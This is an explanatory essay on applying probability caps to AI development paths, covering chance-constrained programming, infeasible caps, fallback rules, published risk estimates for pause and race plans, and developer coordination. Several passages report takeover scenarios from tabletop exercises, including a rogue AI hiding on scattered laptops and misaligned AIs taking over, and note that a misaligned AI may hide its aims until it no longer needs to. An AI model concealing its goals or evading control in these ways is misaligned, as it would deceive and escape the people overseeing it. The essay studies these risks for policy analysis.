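# When every AI development path exceeds the tolerated probability of catastrophe

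## What a probability cap says, and when it permits nothing

A probability cap permits a course of action only if its probability of leading to catastrophe is at or below a fixed level, c. In arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the catastrophe is usually human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and the broad options are to pause development, race ahead, or carry on as now. Anyone who holds that a risk of extinction above 1% is intolerable, whatever the benefits, is proposing a cap with c = 1%. If all three options have a risk above 1%, the cap forbids them all. The world will still follow one of them, and the cap gives no help in choosing which.

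Engineers and regulators have used caps for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and gives examples. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

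Numerical caps on the probability of AI catastrophe are still mostly proposals. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model skill that trigger extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for its risk, though one that is easier to evaluate. They want numerical risk limits to inform major AI decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that the safety practices emerging for advanced general-purpose AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

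### The rule and where it came from

Write A for the set of available options, p(a) for the probability of catastrophe under option a, and b(a) for the benefit of option a if no catastrophe occurs. Catastrophe brings no benefit, so the expected benefit is (1 − p(a)) × b(a). The full rule is:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; (1-p(a))\,b(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(a) \le c$$

An option is permitted if p(a) ≤ c, and the permitted options are ranked by expected benefit. A cap is infeasible when no available option satisfies it, meaning that even the lowest p(a) is above c. The formula gives catastrophe a value of zero and uses the cap to account for how bad it is, whereas a full expected-value calculation would count it as a loss.

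This kind of constraint comes from operations research. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the method as a tool for planning under uncertainty, and *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later described its origin. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil. Its policy was to supply all demand, but demand depended on the weather, and several times the company had been unable to keep up. A first model treated nature as an opponent who always picks the worst weather, which seemed unrealistic. The modellers then turned the policy into a rule that had to hold with a stated, high probability. When the company did fall short, extraordinary measures from outside had to relieve the crisis. A cap on the probability of extinction uses the same mathematics,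 but nobody could remedy extinction afterwards, as outside help could remedy a shortage of heating oil.

Economists had proposed much the same rule. According to Atwood, Watts and colleagues in *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*, Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) proposed maximising expected income subject to a limit on the probability of a very low income. They also describe an older rule by Roy, which minimises that probability. Borch, in *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, describes the classical advice that an insurance company should choose the reinsurance arrangement with the highest expected profit among those that keep the probability of ruin below a chosen level.

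Climate policy offers a good reason to cap a risk rather than weigh it against the benefits. Weighing the costs and benefits of warming means comparing very different kinds of damage, many of them badly understood. *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) explains that a temperature target avoids having to formalise all of this. Policymakers agree on a limit, and analysts look for the cheapest way to keep it. *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty* (Held, Kriegler and colleagues) takes this approach, treating a probabilistic limit on global temperature as a chance constraint. The case for a cap is, if anything, stronger for AI, because people disagree wildly about what number to put on the loss of humanity's future, and a cap doesn't require one.

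Someone still has to choose c, though, and that choice tends to bring back the weighing. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, notes that even proponents of the method admit that the choice of limit may depend on how much expected wealth it costs. He also shows that if the limit is truly fixed, no gain in expected wealth, however large, can make up for even a small rise in risk past it. That violates two axioms of expected utility theory: continuity, which rules out such all-or-nothing priorities, and independence, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses a preference between them. A defender of caps can reply that a cap is meant to rule out such trades.

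### The same options under four caps

This example uses invented numbers to make the mechanism easier to see. The benefits are in arbitrary units, and the probabilities are not estimates of real AI risk.

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit if no catastrophe | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5% | 10 | 9.5 |
| Status quo | 6% | 40 | 37.6 |
| Race | 20% | 60 | 48.0 |

A cap of 25% permits all three options, and race scores highest, at 48. A cap of 10% rules out race, and status quo then scores higher than pause, 37.6 to 9.5. A cap of 5% permits only pause, whose risk is exactly 5%. Any cap below 5%, such as 1%, permits none of the three.

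Arzac gives a table with this pattern. His investor divides wealth between two risky assets and is ruined if final wealth falls below a survival level. If the cap on the probability of ruin is 75% or more, the investor puts everything into the asset with the higher average return and has an expected final wealth of 1.12. A cap of 55% forces a split of about two to one and lowers expected wealth to 0.97, and a cap of 35% forces an even split and lowers it to 0.89. Tightening the cap to 35% therefore gives up some expected wealth for some safety, but for caps under 35% the table lists "no feasible solution", so the method doesn't recommend any split.

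*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)*, a 2019 overview of chance-constrained optimisation, by convention sets the optimal cost of an infeasible problem at plus infinity. This value means only that no solution exists, so it can't be used to tell whether pause comes closer to being acceptable than race does.

### Three ways to read an empty list

On a literal reading of the 1% cap, pause, status quo and race are all wrong choices. This can happen because the cap applies to each option separately, so there may be no option that meets it. The reading suits people who think the cap protects a right of everyone exposed to the risk, since a lack of harmless options does not obviously cancel such a right.

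Or perhaps the cap doesn't apply when no option meets it. Charnes and colleagues state their problem as an instruction that begins "Select, if one exists, a decision rule", and the instruction doesn't apply where none exists. On this view, a decision maker facing the 1% cap can choose any of the three paths without breaching it. But the cap also gives no reason to prefer a 5% risk of catastrophe to a 20% one, which is hard to accept from a rule meant to limit that risk.

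That discomfort is the reason for calling the rule incomplete. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, considers farmers for whom no growing technique may be safe enough. He objects that chance-constrained programming "fails to rank" the techniques in that case, so he adds an instruction for it. A second rule of this kind, which chooses among options when the cap permits none, is a fallback rule. Some software already contains one, so its users get a fallback rule without asking for it. Curtis, Wächter and Zavala, in *A Sequential Algorithm for Solving Nonlinear Optimization Problems with Chance Constraints*, built a search procedure that minimises a mixture of the user's objective and the constraint violation. They prove that if the search settles on a forbidden point, and stays there however little weight the objective receives, no nearby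 point violates the constraints less.

The choice of reading matters even when everyone agrees on what to do. Suppose a government pauses, accepting a 5% risk under a 1% cap. If every option was wrong, the government is accountable for a wrong, perhaps to the people it put at risk. If the rule did not apply, the government broke no rule. If the rule was incomplete, whether the government acted wrongly depends on the fallback. The literal reading can be combined with a fallback, since all three options can be wrong and some worse than others.

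### Impossible, or only expensive

People often call a limit impossible when they mean that keeping it would require a large sacrifice. In the example, the 5% cap permits pause, which yields 28.1 units less benefit than status quo and 38.5 less than race. Someone may find that loss absurd, but their objection is then to the level of c, and no fallback rule applies because a permitted option exists. Under the 1% cap, none of the three options complies, no matter how much benefit one is willing to give up.

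A fourth invented option is to dismantle the world's large AI data centres, with a 0.5% probability of catastrophe and a benefit of 1. Adding it makes the 1% cap feasible, and dismantling is selected as the only option that meets the cap, with an expected benefit of just under 1. Whether a cap is feasible therefore depends on the list of options as much as on c. Anyone who dislikes the option a cap selects has a motive to leave it off the list and claim that the cap cannot be met.

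This problem rarely arises in most regulated industries. In the usual procedure, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the threshold, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and repeats. If the risk stays too high, the activity does not go ahead. For example, an aircraft that fails the test is not flown, so it cannot crash. Refusing nearly always satisfies this kind of cap, because it removes the particular risk that the cap limits. In the AI example, by contrast, pausing still leaves a 5% risk.

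New information can also make a feasible cap infeasible. The climate target that Neubersch and colleagues study requires at least a 66% chance of keeping warming to 2 °C, which amounts to a 34% cap on the probability of exceeding it. They state the target as a probability because it is uncertain how strongly temperature responds to emissions, so no temperature target is certain to hold. But scientists may later learn that the response is strong, and in some of those cases no policy can keep warming below the limit. They report that some studies restore feasibility by cutting off the upper tail of the distribution of climate sensitivity (the warming that a given rise in greenhouse gases produces), which assumes that the worst cases won't occur.

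Sometimes the infeasibility comes from the method of calculation. Atwood and colleagues looked for farm plans with at most a 25% probability of earning less than $52,000. No plan was feasible under an older technique that bounds this probability very cautiously, but their less cautious bound, applied to the same data, allowed one with an expected income of about $78,000. A related choice arises when nobody knows the true probabilities. *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information* (Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a pessimistic constraint, which must hold under every probability distribution compatible with the evidence, from an optimistic one, which must hold under at least one. If estimates for pause run from 3% to 8% and the other two options stay as they were, a 5% cap permits pause under the optimistic constraint but permits nothing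 under the pessimistic one, even though the true probability for pause may be well below 5%.

### What to ask of a fallback rule

If the cap really is infeasible, a fallback rule should at least always choose an option. A second, looser cap doesn't guarantee this. In the example, a 3% cap would also permit nothing, and although a 10% cap would work, it would fail on any list where every option is above 10%. Always choosing an option cannot be the only requirement, because a coin toss would meet it.

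A stricter cap can lead to a riskier choice. Suppose the fallback is "if nothing is permitted, pick the highest expected benefit". As the cap falls from 25% to 10% to 5%, the risk of the selected option falls from 20% to 6% to 5%. At a cap of 1%, nothing is permitted, so the fallback applies and selects race, which raises the risk back to 20%. Someone who wanted to race could therefore get that result by arguing for a cap so strict that it permits nothing.

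Neubersch and colleagues found a similar failure in an earlier climate model, which penalized the probability of missing a temperature target. If getting back under the target costs more than the penalty, the model's best policy is business as usual with maximal emissions, because further warming beyond the target does not increase the penalty. They call this sacrificing the climate, and they propose an axiom against it. Under this axiom, if the world turns out to have overshot its best emissions budget by some amount, the new budget should grow by that amount and no more.

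The hardest requirement is that a fallback respond sensibly to benefits, because people disagree about what is sensible. Everyone should accept a minimum requirement that a fallback choose the more beneficial of two equally risky options and never choose an option that is both riskier and less beneficial than another on the list. A stronger requirement is that a large enough gain in benefit should outweigh a small enough rise in risk. Status quo carries one percentage point more risk than pause and yields almost four times the expected benefit, so a rule that picks pause at c = 1% needs some defence. A rule that picks status quo needs one too, since the cap's supporters wanted to stop benefits from justifying extra risk of catastrophe. Failing the minimum requirement can disqualify a fallback outright, but failing the stronger one counts against it only for people who think such trades are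 legitimate when no option meets the cap.

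## Whether every AI path is really above the cap

In the invented example, pausing carries a 5% risk, so a 1% cap rules out every path. A 1% cap would also rule out every real strategy, according to published estimates. With a cap of 10% or 20%, whether any strategy is permitted depends on the estimate used and its definition of catastrophe. Some people close to the technology think at least one path could be very safe, and others think the danger is slight on every path.

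### The limits people have proposed

People who call the risk from AI unacceptable rarely say what level they would accept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, come close to giving a number in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," they write, so their cap must be below 10%. Their argument suggests that it is far below. They point out that societies take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Dividing 10% by a few hundred gives a few hundredths of one percent,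 before accounting for the difference in deaths.

Britain's nuclear limit on a person's risk of death is one in 10,000 a year, which gives a similar figure over the length of a strategy. Extinction would kill everyone, so a one in 10,000 annual risk of extinction would put each person exactly at the limit. Over a ten-year strategy, that adds up to about 0.1%. Even this is generous to AI, because a limit on one person's risk doesn't account for everybody dying at once.

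The period a cap covers matters as much as the percentage. A path with a 0.1% risk each year stays within a 1% cap for ten years and breaks it in the eleventh. People who argue about extinction from AI usually give one figure for the whole transition to superintelligence without stating a period, and the caps of 1%, 10% and 20% below do the same. Even the 1% cap is about ten times looser than one based on the nuclear comparison.

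### Estimates for whole strategies

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are forecasts averaged over everything governments and companies might do. Applying a cap to individual options requires a separate estimate for each one. Two researchers who have worked together have made a few such estimates.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders five plans by how much political will they need. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover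 at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the others in between.

He is also one of six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that uses some of the same letters for slightly different plans. Its Plan A is a verified deal between the United States and China. The two countries ban rapid, AI-driven AI research, publish what happens in their research data centres, let other companies catch up, and arrange for newly built computing power to be destroyed if the deal collapses. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, rather than around 2030 as the authors would otherwise have expected. In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese projects to buy time. Plan C slows development by a few months at most, to avoid losing to China. Plan D is the unrestrained race, and Plan S shuts down the development of new AI systems while existing ones keep running.

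Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, discussed these plans in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to the published summary, he estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. The summary compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". If the race continues, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not.

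| Path and source of estimate | Estimated risk | 1% cap | 10% cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, Greenblatt | 7%, AI takeover | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Plan A of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo | About 15%, total catastrophe | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Continued race, Kokotajlo | Over 50%, loss of control | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Plan E, Greenblatt | 75%, AI takeover | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

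All five of Greenblatt's plans fail the 1% cap, since none is below 7%. With a 10% cap, two co-authors of one scenario differ on whether a similar plan would pass. They may not disagree about the risks, because their estimates may cover different outcomes. Kokotajlo also worries about a world war and about a few people using AI to seize permanent power, which an estimate of total catastrophe could include but an estimate of AI takeover would not.

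An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. If the cap limits extinction alone, a 7% risk of takeover exceeds a 1% cap only if more than one in seven takeovers would end in extinction. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems able to disempower humanity permanently would plausibly cause its extinction, and on that view the risk is well above the cap. Someone who expects the AIs to leave survivors could conclude that Plan A stays within it.

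A cap on the permanent loss of human control could rule out a plan even if it works as intended. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist, and most of them involve surrendering control. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes a similar end for Plan A, in which people hand control to the AIs in 2040 if the plan succeeds. If a deliberate handover counts as a permanent loss of control, Plan A's success would exceed the cap regardless of the 15% figure.

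*AI 2040* contains reasoning close to that of a cap. It guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies keep racing because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. It agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but refuses to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship, and says it would rather recommend something "actually good". Like a cap, this rejects every option on the list and prompts a search for another. The plan it recommends is still a lesser evil, though a much smaller one than the race. Kokotajlo estimates its risk at about 15%, and the AI Futures Project announced it as "The least bad plan we currently know of".

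### Who thinks a path could pass

MIRI's governance team thinks one path is acceptable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use them. In the US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, and in Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The team rates each scenario on four dangers:

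| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. The team finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the halt. Someone who accepts these ratings would say the cap can be met, provided that "low" is low enough. But the ratings are words, and "low" could mean 0.1% or 5%. The same table describes the halt as hard to implement and "Not a complete strategy". Development is supposed to resume when researchers have good reason to think they can proceed safely, perhaps after decades. A fair estimate of the risk on this path has to include the chance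 that the halt fails and the risk after it ends.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people who study AI safety with the help of AIs are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks a full shutdown "has a shot", which is far short of a 99% chance of success. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A largely because he expects a shutdown agreement to break down eventually. If each is right about the other's plan, neither plan stays under a strict cap.

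Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make [the risks] very small". He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

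In terms of the cap, Amodei objects that the list of options is too coarse. "Carry on" covers both careful and careless development, and careful development might fall below the cap even if the average of the two is above it. This is consistent with his earlier, gloomier forecast, cited by Scher and colleagues, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Suppose people have an even chance of making the right choices, and the risk is 1% if they do. The risk if they don't would have to be between 19% and 49% to give his overall range. So a person can think the overall risk is high and still believe that some path is below the cap.

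Amodei gives little reason to believe it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, that is, how to give it goals that people would endorse. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei does call for coordination with China on safety, and Lifland concedes that Amodei never says outright that a domestic slowdown would be enough.

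Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates from his modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, which is useful but far short of many years. He would rather pause AI research at once and negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. If he is right about how much time safety takes, failed talks would probably leave no path with a very small risk of catastrophe.

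Some people think the ordinary path is much safer than any of this suggests. Timothy B. Lee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, finds *AI 2040* implausible from the start because he does not think superintelligence implies anything near omnipotence. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% gave it less than 10%, so most respondents could accept a 10% cap without concluding that it forbids the present course. We cannot tell from this result how many could do the same with a 1% cap.

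### How a pause could end in catastrophe

A pause is the most obvious candidate for a path below the cap, though it may not remove enough of the danger. How much it removes depends first on who pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States pausing alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

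Secret projects could undermine even a worldwide agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a covert project is more worrying under a complete halt than under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing and can adjust their speed to stay ahead. Under a halt, a hidden group with few chips may eventually pull ahead because nobody else is advancing. Scher and colleagues would counter such projects with inspections and a ban on keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict some research, since better algorithms can let a small stock of chips do more.

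The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Perhaps four ended in the same position. Most of the world had agreed to shut AI development down, the United States or China or both were running a small secret project on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered laptops. The rogue AI had prompted the agreement, so the shutdown came after the danger it was supposed to prevent. Those exercises ran out of time before the situation was resolved.

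An agreement that collapses can leave things worse than before. If countries keep building data centres during a slowdown, they may have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power when racing resumes, which would make the race faster. For this reason, *AI 2040* proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, and that some be built in third countries so that destroying them need not start a war. In roughly two of the exercises, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could study the AIs, and safety research made little progress. After some years a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

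A war unrelated to AI could also end an agreement. Kokotajlo gives the example of a conflict over Taiwan during which the two sides stop showing each other their research. Enforcement is also dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the current course does.

A long pause leaves the world exposed to other dangers that AI might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the risk from superintelligence this century into the chance that someone builds it and the chance of catastrophe afterwards. A pause can lower both, but neither includes these other dangers. If advanced AI would have cut the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points (an invented figure), a twenty-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk,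 almost all of a 1% cap on catastrophe from every cause. The added risk could be smaller, because both Plan S and the MIRI treaty let people keep using existing AI, which would still provide some of that protection.

### Where the percentages come from

Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's figures are informed personal judgements. *AI 2040* draws on experience inside OpenAI, conversations with experts at the leading companies, and the tabletop exercises. But nobody has observed a transition to superintelligence under any plan, and *AI 2040* compares predicting the effects of its policy to working out how best to fight a third world war.

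The exercises give less support than their number suggests. Only about ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. Those went much better on average, though a couple failed badly. But the person playing the AIs decides whether they turn out to be aligned, so the exercises can't show how likely an AI is to be misaligned, which is the main thing one needs to know. They are good for finding sequences of events that nobody had thought of.

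Even perfect simulations would have to be run many times. Ten independent runs without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of about 26%. Showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 independent runs, all without a catastrophe. Regulators can come closer to this much testing with aircraft parts, because they can test many copies of a part and let some break.

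Comparisons between plans are also uncertain because some plans have been studied more closely than others. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, says that nobody has publicly played through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, so the rivals are more likely to have undiscovered problems. He also admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Greenblatt's estimates for the two extreme plans, 7% and 75%, are far enough apart that their order would probably hold even with large errors. But the better plan's risk could be 12% or 0.8% instead of 7%, and whether the plan falls under a cap depends on that figure.

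### Above the cap, or not shown to be below it

Two different claims can hide behind the statement that no path meets the cap. Write l(a) and u(a) for the lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe that the evidence leaves open for option a. Then:

$$\text{Known to be infeasible:}\quad l(a) > c \;\text{ for every } a \in A$$

$$\text{Not shown to be feasible:}\quad u(a) > c \;\text{ for every } a \in A$$

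The second claim is easy to defend for the real choice about AI with a 1% cap. The first would require evidence that even the best path has a risk above 1%, which nobody has. That evidence would have to rule out the possibility that alignment is fairly easy or that a worldwide halt would hold. Someone very confident that alignment is hard and treaties are fragile may still believe the first claim, but the available evidence isn't strong enough that everyone else must agree.

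To see why the difference matters, suppose the 5% risk of a pause in the invented example is an average of two cases. The risk is 0.5% if no country has hidden a large stock of AI chips, and 45.5% if one has. A government is 90% confident that none has, so the average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 45.5% = 5%. The 1% cap and the other two options are unchanged.

The sensible response is to look for the chips. There is a 90% chance that an accurate inspection will find no hidden stock, which would put the risk of a pause at 0.5%, within the cap. A government that had declared the cap infeasible and applied a fallback rule might already have chosen to race. If inspectors can seize any hidden stock they find, cutting the risk in that case from 45.5% to 5%, the combined risk of "pause, inspect and seize" is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. This option meets the cap even before the inspection results are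 known, provided the inspection itself adds no more than 0.05 percentage points of risk.

Suppose instead that the risk of a pause would stay between 4% and 6% whatever anyone found out, and that no available measure would lower it. Inspection would not make it possible to meet the cap, and waiting for more evidence would only delay the choice. The government would need a fallback immediately.

A cap can reasonably be read as applying to the government's best current estimate. That estimate is 5% in both cases, so on that reading both break the cap today, and plain pause is forbidden for now. But the cases still differ, because only the first has another option to add to the list. The usual rule in safety regulation, which forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, doesn't help to distinguish the two cases, since it forbids pause, status quo and race alike.

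The real estimates look more like the first case. Much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns how hard alignment is, and Kokotajlo calls the amount of work it will take a "big unknown". Some of that uncertainty might shrink with time and research. But a misaligned AI may be harder to detect than a warehouse of chips. If it understands its situation, it may hide its aims until it no longer needs to. Plan A partly allows for this by letting countries extend the slowdown until alignment is solved. Even so, Plan A says its most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe.

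In the example, if inspectors missed half of all hidden stocks, "pause, inspect and seize" would carry a risk of about 3%, well above the 1% cap. To keep the risk within the cap, they could miss no more than about one stock in eighty, even if the inspections added no risk of their own.

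## Whose options, over what period, and against what baseline

The government in the inspection example could choose for the whole world, which no real decision maker can do. A company controls its own training runs, and a government controls, at best, the companies on its territory. Whether a cap is infeasible depends on whose options are counted, how long the cap runs, and whether it limits the whole risk or only the part that an option adds. Changing any of these can make an infeasible cap feasible, or the reverse, even if all the estimates stay the same.

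### One developer, or both together

Suppose only two developers can build superintelligence, and each can either pause or race. A catastrophe would hit everyone, so each combination of choices has a single probability of catastrophe. The numbers are again invented.

| | Other developer pauses | Other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer pauses** | 0.5% | 12% |
| **This developer races** | 12% | 10% |

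The two developers can meet a 1% cap on the risk of catastrophe by both pausing, which leaves a risk of 0.5%. But a developer who is sure the other will race can't meet the cap alone. Pausing would leave a 12% risk and racing a 10% risk. Racing exceeds the cap by 9 points rather than 11, so it is the smaller violation. If both developers reason this way, both race, each has predicted the other correctly, and the world runs a 10% risk even though both could have paused.

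The argument for racing assumes that a lone racer is more dangerous than two. That could be true if the racer is the less careful developer, and if the one that pauses loses its influence over how the technology develops. But two racers may push each other to cut corners. If the probability of catastrophe with a lone racer were 8% instead of 12%, a developer facing a racing rival still couldn't meet the cap, but pausing would exceed it by less than racing would. So the fact that a developer can't meet the cap alone doesn't imply that it should race.

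Game theorists call this a coordination problem. A developer who wants to keep the risk low prefers to pause if the other pauses, and lacks only the assurance that it will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A company that values profit might prefer to race while its rival pauses. A cap removes that temptation as long as the company expects its rival to pause, because under the cap no profit can justify raising the risk from 0.5% to 12%. Once the company expects its rival to race, both choices exceed the cap, so the cap no longer restrains it.

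Few developers would be certain either way. Let q be the probability that the other one races. In percent, the risks are then:

$$\text{pause: } 0.5 + 11.5q \qquad\qquad \text{race: } 12 - 2q$$

Pausing meets the 1% cap only if q is at most about 4.3%. Racing has the lower risk only if q is above about 85%, so a developer would have to be very pessimistic about its rival for this argument to favour racing. Between those values, no option meets the cap, but pausing is safer. If q is 50%, for example, pausing carries a 6.25% risk and racing 11%.

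A developer might also be able to commit to pausing if the other does and racing otherwise. If it can see what the other is doing in time to respond, this commitment is never worse than an unconditional decision to pause or to race. The risk is 10% if the other developer races and 0.5% if it pauses. But a rival might only pretend to pause, and to keep the risk within 1%, the chance of an undetected race must again be below about 4.3%. This is harder with more rivals. If there are five, each 99% likely to pause as promised, the chance that at least one cheats is 4.9%, which is too high if one cheat is enough to bring the risk to 12%.

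Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has floated a similar idea, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements about intermediate-range missiles. The company said that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. His suspicion is reasonable, because a conditional offer commits a company to little when nobody expects the condition to be met. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would make the same offer.

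### A risk per year, or a risk in total

Imagine two paths for humanity as a whole. On the first, it holds off from building superintelligence and faces a 0.2% risk of catastrophe every year for fifty years. On the second, it builds superintelligence now, at a one-off risk of 5%, and faces 0.01% a year afterwards. To find the total, multiply the chances of getting through each stage and subtract the result from one:

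$$\text{Wait: } 1 - 0.998^{50} \approx 9.5\%$$

$$\text{Build now: } 1 - 0.95 \times 0.9999^{50} \approx 5.5\%$$

An annual cap limits the risk in any one year, and a cumulative cap limits the total over a stated period. Of these two paths, each cap can allow the one that the other rules out.

| Cap | Wait | Build now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in any year | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 0.1% in any year | Forbidden | Forbidden |
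| 6% over fifty years | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 5% over fifty years | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A path that used the full annual cap of 0.5% every year would reach a total risk of about 22%, so the annual cap is less strict than it looks. Which path is riskier also depends on the length of the cumulative period, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose the period that gives it. Over ten years, waiting carries a 2% risk and building now carries 5.1%. The totals are equal after about 27 years, and over a century waiting carries an 18% risk, compared with about 6% for building now.

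In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes state risks, which last as long as humanity remains in some vulnerable condition, from transition risks, which come from passing through a change. The danger from asteroids is a state risk, and it grows with the time spent exposed. The danger from building superintelligence for the first time is mostly a transition risk, and it depends more on how well people handle the change than on when it happens. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, but a transition risk is often a reason to take longer to prepare.

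An annual cap works well for state risks but poorly for transition risks, because a developer can comply by spreading a transition risk over several years. A 5% risk spread evenly over eleven years comes to less than 0.5% a year, so a 0.5% annual cap would permit it even though the total risk is the same. The "build now" path would exceed the cap in its first year but comply in every later year.

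A cumulative cap with no end date has the opposite fault, because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to more than the cap. At 0.01% a year, the total passes 5% after a little over five centuries. A path can stay within such a cap forever only if its yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If the 0.2% yearly risk of waiting shrank by a twentieth each year, for example, the total would never exceed 4%.

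Most advocates of a pause want to wait and then build, so they face both kinds of risk. Suppose humanity waits ten years at 0.2% a year, uses the time to cut the transition risk from 5% to 2.5%, then builds and faces 0.01% a year for the other forty years. The total is 4.8%. This path meets the 5% cumulative cap, which the other two failed, though the transition would still exceed the annual cap of 0.5%. If the preparation cut the transition risk only to 3.2%, the total would be about 5.5%, the same as for building now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) similarly argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

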